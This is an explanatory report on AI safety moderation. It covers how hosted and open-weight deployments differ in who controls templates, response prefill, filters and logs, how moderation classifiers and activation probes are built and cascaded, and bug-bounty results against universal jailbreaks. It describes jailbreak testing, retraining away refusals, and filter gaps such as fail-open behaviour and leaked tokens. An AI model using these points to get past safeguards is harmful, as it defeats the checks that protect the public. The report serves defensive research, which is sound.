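# External output moderation and raw completion access in hosted and open language models

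## How hosted services and downloadable models differ

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on this operation. People use these models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on a provider's servers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run.

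Who runs a model matters for safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add external moderation, which is separate software that reads each prompt and answer, holds back text, and keeps records that may lead to a closed account. Someone who runs a downloaded model decides whether to use any such software and also controls exactly what text goes into the model. This control over the input is called raw completion access. The model continues whatever text it receives, whereas an ordinary chat service accepts a conversation and leaves the whole next answer to the model.

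### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number. The vocabulary is fixed before training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. At each step the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a reserved end token or the software reaches a length limit. In symbols, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is a product of such steps:

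p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula takes the question and the reply so far as a single input and processes both in the same way. For the tenth word of a reply, that input includes the question and the first nine words.

The weights are the numbers used in this calculation. The smaller of OpenAI's two models has 20.9 billion weights, stored in a 12.8-gibibyte file, and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger has 116.8 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

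Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text resembling a scraped web page, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

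The further training begins with instruction tuning. The developer continues next-token training on examples of questions with good answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens towards the error that training reduces. In an exercise that Lambert supplies with the book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it gives short answers and stops. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. All of this training changes which continuations are likely but leaves the loop the same.

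### How a conversation becomes one text

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for the operator's instructions, *user* for the person's messages, and *assistant* for the model's replies. A chat template is a short piece of code that joins these messages into a single sequence, with special tokens between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and have no linguistic content.

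Suppose someone asks which houseplants are poisonous to cats. The template writes the operator's instructions, perhaps with today's date, between markers that open and close the system's turn. It then writes the user's question between its own markers and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there, and its training makes an answer to the question the likely continuation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for downloadable models, warns that without the last marker some models continue writing the user's message.

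The markers in a chat template vary from model to model. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers even though they were built from the same base model. The wrong markers make a model's answers drastically worse, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which placed identical text under different roles, recorded the exact markers for each model it tested. With open-weight models, the template normally comes in the same download as the weights.

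Roles also determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts by following system messages first, then the developer building the application, then the user, with the assistant's own text and tool output last. The model recognises these roles by their markers, so whoever assembles the final text decides which words count as the operator's and which as the user's. They can also write the first words of the answer, which is known as response prefill. A visitor to an ordinary chat service writes only in the user's turn.

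### Refusals in the weights, filters around them

For a harmful request, a developer would want something other than a helpful continuation, and there are two places to arrange that.

Refusal training puts the safeguard in the model itself. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request by adjusting the same billions of numbers that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, not by adding a list of forbidden topics. Every copy of the weights therefore carries the training, on any machine, with no connection to the developer. Refusals are still as uncertain as the rest of the model's output. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati,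 2026) describes the guarantees from such training as statistical, not formal, and lists needless refusals of harmless requests among its persistent faults.

External moderation is software outside the model. Typically a classifier, often a smaller model, sorts the prompt, the answer or both into categories, and the surrounding program allows or blocks the text based on the result. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard are examples. An operator can update or replace a classifier without changing the main model, which Ramnauth and colleagues consider its main advantage. They also point out that a classifier is limited to the categories and labelled examples used to build it. Companies that host their own models tend to combine safety training with external moderation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely and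 then adds further layers that check inputs and outputs.

Operators also write safety instructions into the system message. These instructions are text in the prompt, controlled by whoever fills in the template, so they belong to neither group. Ramnauth and colleagues note that requesting a behaviour in a prompt does not guarantee it.

The two main kinds of control, those inside the model and those on the platform, survive different changes. Copying the weights to another computer preserves the refusal training but leaves out the filters. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, Ansari (2026) concludes that further training can remove the controls inside a model while those on the platform can persist. Platform controls also depend on the owner choosing to keep them.

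### One request in three settings

Any capable model would give much the same answer to the question about cats and houseplants, but who handles the exchange depends on the setting. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, and the user who sends requests, and notes that in general they are different parties. In the simplest arrangement, the developer is also the deployer.

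When the cat owner types the question into the developer's own app, it arrives under an account. The developer's servers add a system message, apply the template, run whatever checks the developer has chosen, generate the answer and send it back. The owner doesn't see the template or the text it produced, and can't choose how the reply begins unless the developer's interface allows it.

The developer of a hosted model controls its filters, though customers who build on the API sometimes have some control too. Ansari compared four providers' documentation from May 2026. Anthropic enforced its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offered customers a free moderation endpoint to call before or after the main request. Google let customers choose how strictly to block four categories, including harassment and dangerous content, but they could not change its filters for child sexual abuse material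 and personal information.

The provider of a hosted model controls both the usage records and the customer's account. By default, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but some customers could obtain zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not store prompts and answers. Anthropic's policy allowed it to slow a customer's access, then suspend it, and then end it. If the cat owner asks through a veterinary clinic's website that runs on a hosted model, the clinic holds the account and writes the system message, and the owner may have no account with the model's developer.

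Another company can also host an open-weight model. Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI specialize in this, and large clouds such as Amazon Bedrock offer it too (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*). The cat owner or the clinic has an account with the host, which runs the published weights on its own machines. The host normally uses the template that came with the weights, since the model performs badly without it, but it could write another. It also decides whether its interface lets users supply the opening of an answer, and it handles logs and suspensions.

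When another company hosts a downloadable model, the model's developer is not involved in running it. If the model is one of Alibaba's Qwen series, Alibaba need not receive the user's question, gets no log of it from the host and has no user account to close. The model keeps its refusal training, which is in the weights, but not Alibaba's filters. Any replacement filters depend on the host and the customer. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Bedrock Guardrails, as a paid layer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) found that most closed models behind APIs come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters, so the lack of standard safety tools most affects people building with open models.

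A user who downloads a model's weights and a program to run them can ask a question on a private computer without sending it to any company. *The Self-Correction Illusion* used one such program, Ollama, which served each open-weight model with that model's own template. The computer's owner can edit the template or the opening of the answer, decides whether to keep a log, and needs no account. Outputs are filtered only if the owner installs a filter. One option is gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable classifier; OpenAI lets developers decide how, "if at all", to use its conclusions.

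In the model card for its downloadable models, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could train the models to bypass their refusals after release, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. It also says businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A harmless question about houseplants doesn't require those safeguards, but without them, the model's refusal training is the only protection against a harmful request, and the computer's owner may have altered that training.

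### Hosted or local, closed or open

"Hosted" and "local" describe where a model runs, while "closed" and "open" describe who may have a copy of its weights. People often treat "hosted" and "closed" as the same thing. Open weights alone don't make a model open source, a term that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for models whose training data and code are also public.

A closed model can run on another company's platform. Ansari's survey shows that Anthropic's Claude models are served through Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's models through Amazon and Microsoft. The platform can then add its own controls to the developer's. On Google's platform, a Google classifier checks images sent to Claude for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filtering. Ordinary users can't run a closed model on their own computers because they can't download its weights.

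Open-weight models get heavy use through hosted services. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, had open weights. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts, so companies' servers processed all of those tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts total traffic, including closed models, at 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its customers may not be typical. Lambert, who collects figures on open-model use, calls all existing measurements of it very imprecise.

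Size explains part of the pattern. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model from Chinese laboratories had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a 华尔街见闻 news report on a Hugging Face study. At 4.25 bits per parameter, which OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, the biggest of these would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used capability index, and the best able to run on a single server scored ten points below.

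By contrast, among models of known size in the Hugging Face study, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a host needs to download a model only once to serve it to any number of customers. But the figures do suggest that people who want a leading open model will usually pay a company to run it, and that company could filter outputs, log use and suspend access if it chose to.

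| | Developer's own service | Another company hosting an open-weight model | Private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Developer | Host, usually keeping the one supplied with the weights | Computer's owner |
| Opening of the answer | Model, unless the developer's interface accepts one | Model, unless the host's interface accepts one | Computer's owner, or the model by default |
| Refusal training | Developer, who can retrain the model in service | Present as released, unless someone retrains the copy | Present as released, unless someone retrains the copy |
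| Filters | Developer, with some settings open to customers | Host or customer, if either adds them | Computer's owner, if they install any |
| Logs | Developer, within any retention agreement | Host, within any retention agreement | Computer's owner |
| Account | Developer can suspend it | Host can suspend it | None needed |

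## How moderation classifiers work

A moderation classifier scores how likely a text is to fall in a restricted category and flags the text if the score is above a set threshold. To build a classifier, a developer writes a policy, collects examples of text the policy allows and text it restricts, trains a model on them and chooses the threshold. Anthropic, which uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has published the fullest account of this process.

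### From a written policy to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The constitution also lists what the model may discuss, such as common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without these permitted categories, a classifier could easily learn to flag chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues call the categories essential for limiting needless refusals.

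Other policies grade content by severity. Microsoft's filter for the models it sells on its Azure cloud covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each as safe, low, medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

In computer security, the subject of a request is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, treats writing a security patch as always harmless and stealing credentials as always harmful. It treats scanning a network or testing it for weaknesses as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A classifier built on this policy has to distinguish a company's test of its own network from an intruder's scan, though both may use the same commands.

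Language models write most of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to refuse to write requests for every category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals. The team then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system message and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards). An automated attacker wrote more jailbreak attempts. The team paid contractors for ordinary harmless conversations instead of using customers' chats. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the constitution and generate a new set of examples.

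Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and a greater variety of rewriting each generally improved detection.

Synthetic examples need careful labels because a harmful request does not always produce harmful text. Alfano and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals against a model working as an agent, taking actions through software tools. The model sometimes refused or gave only harmless help, so the team had a language model label what happened at each point in the record, regardless of the attacker's goal.

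### Training the classifier and setting the threshold

The classifier is often a language model itself, with further training for this one task. For prompts, Sharma and colleagues placed the user's text inside a template that describes the task and trained the model to give its verdict as the next token. For answers, they added a small output layer that turns the model's state after each token into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training reduces this quantity:

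L = λ × L_next-token + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the probability after token *t*. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes a wrong probability by −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. The other term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, which keeps the model from drifting too far from its original training.

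A service that stops an answer partway can't undo that decision, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues wanted training to reflect this, but if only the highest score counts, the training signal passes through a single token and learning can become unstable. So they started training with the score at each token and gradually shifted to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through.

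Instead of training a classifier, a developer can give an ordinary language model written instructions for spotting harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this with several Gemini models at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tried eight alternative sets of instructions, but none significantly improved on the original. Sharma and colleagues preferred trained classifiers because they could use new examples to correct particular weaknesses and needed less compute to run the classifiers.

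The threshold determines whether borderline text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their prompt and answer classifiers, discarded any pair with too many false positives, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts. For example, they allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT logs. The limit was five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. An earlier prototype, tuned to stop attacks almost regardless of the drawbacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website.

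According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure's filter by default blocks content rated medium or high in both prompts and answers. Any customer can make the filter stricter or more lenient, but turning it off requires Microsoft's approval.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's threshold. In later work, Anthropic's researchers set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Alfano and colleagues let theirs flag up to 5% of harmless records, but chose harmless records that were hard to tell from attacks. The two percentages come from different tests, and neither predicts how often a typical customer would trigger the filter.

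### Prompts, answers and whole exchanges

An input classifier processes only the prompt and can block a request before the main model starts generating an answer. An output classifier processes the answer, so it can catch harmful text even when the request looked innocent. The simplest output classifiers do not take the prompt as input.

An answer can be misread without its prompt because people can give words new meanings during a conversation. Suppose a family planning a surprise party tells a chatbot to call the cake "the book" and the guest of honour "the librarian". The chatbot might then advise them to collect the book on Friday and keep it away from the librarian. Someone reading only that answer would think it was about a library. Even without code words, an answer such as "yes, about twice that amount" could refer to flour or to a drug dose.

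Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up coded language, so that their output classifier would not face answers it couldn't interpret. But further testing at Anthropic found harmful exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked bad enough on its own to flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

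The exchange classifier first checks only the prompt. As the main model writes, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches, each time taking into account the prompt and the answer so far. It stores its calculations for the text it has already read, a technique known as prompt caching, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch, which would be slow. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier they already used for prompts and gave it whole exchanges, which required no new training method.

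Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt against the new arrangement. It cost about 50% more to run because a fairly large model, rather than a smaller one, now read every answer.

Commercial filters vary in how much of a conversation they check. Microsoft says that in Azure's chat interface, the four harm categories apply to the latest user message. For agents, Microsoft also offers checks, currently in preview, on the instructions a model sends to a tool and on what the tool returns. These checks are useful because an agent's actions can do harm before it writes a final answer.

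### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat services usually stream an answer, displaying it as the model produces it. An operator could instead wait for the full answer and check it once, but the user would see an empty screen while a long answer was being produced. With streaming, the operator must either hold text until a check is complete or show it while the check runs.

By default, Azure collects a stretch of the answer, runs the filter, and then releases the text or returns an error, repeating this until the answer ends. The user sees the answer arrive in blocks. With the asynchronous filter, text appears token by token while the filter runs in the background, and the stream stops if the filter finds a violation. According to *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees that the stop signal arrives within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending text, about the length of a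 long English paragraph.

The customer's application can then remove the text from the screen, and Microsoft strongly recommends building in this feature, but the user may already have read or copied the text. Microsoft suggests the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice. Its default, synchronous mode scans each block before the user sees it, while asynchronous mode sends blocks immediately and cuts off later ones once a scan finds a problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as a phone number in the middle of a sentence. This is presumably because the service would have to alter text it had already sent.

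Operators who hold text also choose how much to hold. Bedrock's agents run a check every 50 characters unless the customer sets a different interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A 2,000-character answer therefore needs about 40 checks by default. An interval of 500 characters would reduce that to four but deliver the answer in larger pieces. Microsoft estimates that each point in the process where a customer adds a check adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

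These systems also need a rule for what to do when the filter fails. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The response then carries an error message, and Microsoft advises customers to check for it. Even a working classifier is no help if the software doesn't act on its output. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after a flag. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs in their own tests and now treat reliable infrastructure as part of security.

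Streaming also changes what a classifier has to learn, because many filters are trained on complete answers and half an answer is unlike their training examples. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses this with a monitor that works alongside the main model and was trained on 29,000 prompts and answers labelled token by token. StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), reads a partial answer and predicts how harmful the likely continuations would be, which avoids having to mark the exact point where the harm begins. On the paper's streaming benchmark, it stopped more unsafe answers in time than a comparable monitor trained on answers with that point marked. Forecasting risks stopping some answers that would have turned out harmless.

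### Activation probes

Running a second language model to check everything the first one writes takes a lot of computation. An activation probe avoids most of this computation by reusing calculations the main model has already done. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

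The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system is about as simple as a classifier can be. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The symbol ψₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, joined into one long list. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number. Zero corresponds to a probability of one half, a positive number to "probably harmful" and a negative number to "probably harmless". Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer and found that detection got worse with fewer layers.

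For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

The probe is difficult to train because each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or not, but the probe has to score every token so that the service can stop an answer in progress. Most of the tokens in a harmful exchange are ordinary words, and nobody has marked where the harm is. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

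#### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

One change reduces false alarms from single words. A harmless answer may contain a token that happens to produce a high score, and a single high score is enough to stop the answer. During training, the team therefore replaced each logit with the average of the latest M logits:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, where m = M

The classifier averages logits over a window of M = 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens in a row have logits of −2 and the next has a logit of 8, the last token alone gives a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all sixteen is −1.375, which gives about 20%. A harmful passage should produce high scores over many tokens, so its average stays high. Longer windows eventually made detection worse.

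In deployment, the probe uses a running average instead. It combines each new logit with the previous average in fixed proportions, so the software stores one number rather than the last sixteen logits.

#### The softmax-weighted loss

The other change concerns the opening of a harmful exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. That one is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the probe is trained on the same paragraph with opposite labels. The best it can do is give the paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

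Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

The first formula is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scores. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large τ weights all positions almost equally. The team used τ = 1.

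For example, an exchange labeled "harmful" might have only two positions: a harmless opening with an averaged logit of −4 and a later, harmful part with an averaged logit of 2. Their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The opening has a penalty of 4.02, because the probe scored it as harmless, and the later part has a penalty of 0.13. A plain average would be 2.07, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the probe to score harmless text as harmful. The weighted total is 0.14, with little of it from the opening, so training puts little pressure on the probe to change the opening's score.

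If the same two scores come from an exchange labelled "harmless", the high score is a false alarm with a penalty of 2.13. The weighting keeps almost all of that penalty, whereas a plain average would halve it. This suits the service because one confident mistake is enough to block the rest of a good answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately on stored jailbreak attempts. Each improved detection, and the two together worked best.

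#### Finer labels and longer prompts

Alfano and colleagues addressed the labelling problem by having a language model divide each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk by working through a fixed series of policy questions. If the questions led to conflicting verdicts, the chunk got no label and served only as context. Labelling chunks separately lets the probe learn that a refusal is harmless even when it follows a harmful request. The team kept a version of the softmax weighting but applied it within each chunk.

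The probe also carries a small memory from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier messages. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6%, but this figure doesn't account for the separate graphics processor that ran the probe.

Long prompts cause a different problem for probes that average their scores over the entire prompt, because a few harmful lines barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes check only the prompts that users send to Gemini, tried using the highest score instead, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Both designs worked better on long prompts, even when trained on short examples. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost over ten times as much.

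### Cascades and their cost

Most conversations with a chatbot are plainly harmless, and checking every one with a large classifier wastes computing power. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Its average cost per exchange is:

C = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the first, lighter check, c₂ is the compute used by the second, heavier check, and e is the share of exchanges that the first check escalates to the second.

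In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both classifiers were language models. The smaller cost about a third as much as the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the larger classifier's cost as one unit:

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

Checking every exchange with the larger classifier would take 1 unit of compute, so the cascade, at 0.433 units, uses less than half as much. The lighter check runs on every exchange, so it accounts for 0.333 of those units, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

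By the same formula, halving the compute used by the first-stage classifier would lower C to 0.267, while halving the share of escalated traffic would lower it only to 0.383. The team replaced that classifier, a small language model, with a probe that uses almost no compute. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

| Arrangement | Cheap check, c₁ | Share escalated, e | Average cost, C |
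|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | none | all traffic | 1 |
| Small language model, then large classifier | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.433 |
| Probe, then large classifier | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The drop from 0.433 to 0.055 is a factor of 7.9, which Cunningham and colleagues report as roughly 8. The reduction is about fortyfold compared with their original exchange classifier, but part of that comes from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system adds about 1% compute overhead when it guards Claude Opus 4.0.

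In a cascade, the first classifier uses less compute and the second checks only the exchanges that the first escalates. However accurate the second classifier is, it can't catch what the first one misses, so developers set the first one's threshold low. The resulting false alarms would be intolerable if each led to a refusal, but they usually lead only to a second check, which the user may never notice.

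#### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, Anthropic's system doesn't discard the probe's opinion. It combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −1. The combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of 66%. If the classifier instead gave −4, a much stronger signal that the exchange was harmless, the combined score would be −0.70, or 33%. The system compares the result with a threshold to decide whether to stop the answer. It uses this formula only for the roughly 6% of exchanges that the probe escalates.

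Two classifiers are worth combining if they make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. The exact weights given to the two classifiers don't seem to matter much, since equal weights did almost as well in their tests.

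Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. In their tests, this cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone and used the language model for about 8% of prompts, though the margins of error were wide. The design avoids running the language model on the most obvious attacks, but the language model can't correct the probe's mistakes when the scores fall outside the middle range.

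### OpenAI's classifiers and general-purpose tools

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks the topic of the text. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the company described this stage for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether text concerns biology. Text about biology goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the policy before deciding whether the answer may be shown.

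Anthropic's lightweight classifier checks for signs of an attack, whereas OpenAI's checks for a topic. A topic is probably easier to recognise, and the filter doesn't have to infer the user's intent, but it also escalates harmless requests such as biology homework. The value of e in the cost formula therefore depends on how many people ask about biology, so the method suits topics that make up a small part of traffic. It would work poorly for computer security on a service used mainly by programmers.

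OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 while the company was preparing its Astra model for release, describes three layers of protection against misuse: the model's own refusals, classifiers that run during a conversation, and later detection from stored activity. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes, or activation classifiers, for computer misuse to the second of these layers. For Astra, it also deployed classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it from doing anything unauthorised, even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

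Developers outside large laboratories can use ready-made classifiers. OpenAI's moderation endpoint takes text or images and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as harassment or self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the same technology among the tools that helped keep explicit and other harmful material out of the training data. Meta's Llama Guard is a downloadable language model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and names the category involved.

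Anthropic's classifiers learn their policy from thousands of synthetic examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's downloadable classifier, the developer instead supplies a written policy along with the text to be judged, and the model reasons about the two together. A small games forum could write its own rules about cheating and apply them the same day, but each check takes longer to compute.

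All three tools work on text, so a developer can use them with any model, including one that another company hosts. A probe needs the main model's activations, which ordinary APIs do not return, and it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Someone running an open-weight model has access to its activations and could train a probe, but would first have to collect labelled examples.

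## How well the classifiers perform

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how many attacks its classifiers stop and how many harmless exchanges they flag. It tests them mainly through red teaming, in which people try to break a system on the developer's behalf. Its main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most restricted questions in a domain.

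Sharma and colleagues use a calculation to show why universality matters. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps to make, and a novice with an unguarded model's help has a 95% chance of completing each step. The chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose that safeguards leave the novice with a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer, which gives a 50% chance of success, for the rest. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of finishing falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of the safeguards. But it explains why Anthropic counts how many questions an attack gets answered, rather than only checking whether it ever works.

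### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. It ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, with 183 active participants. Each tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

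Grading the answers was difficult because a jailbroken model may give vague or wrong ones. The team had a model without safety training answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist of key points. A language model then counted how many of those points appeared in an attacker's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the one from the model without safety training.

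None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant passed on six questions across all their reports combined. Even this result may overstate the attackers' success, because many of the highest-scoring answers were very long, and Sharma and colleagues think they earned points through length without being very useful.

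However, the earlier version refused 44% of traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. The team built an improved version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic, 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. They also increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

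The 86% covers only workable attacks, because the team had discarded every prompt that failed against a model with no safety training. It is therefore not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. When Sharma and colleagues instead used a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers added. In both tests, the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of the attacks that got past the model's safety training.

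The 0.38-point figure is also for a narrow filter. A version of the improved classifiers covering the wider set of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude's ordinary traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic spent a week inviting the public to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got an answer to at least one question held more than 300,000 chats with the model, over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

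The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have retrained them after studying the successful attempts.

### The 2026 system

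Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounty rounds while developing the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe. Participants accessed the guarded model through an API and tried to find one strategy that worked on eight weapons questions. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across rounds. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, so an attack could be high-risk without being universal.

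The finished system combines a probe with a language-model classifier. Participants attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives.

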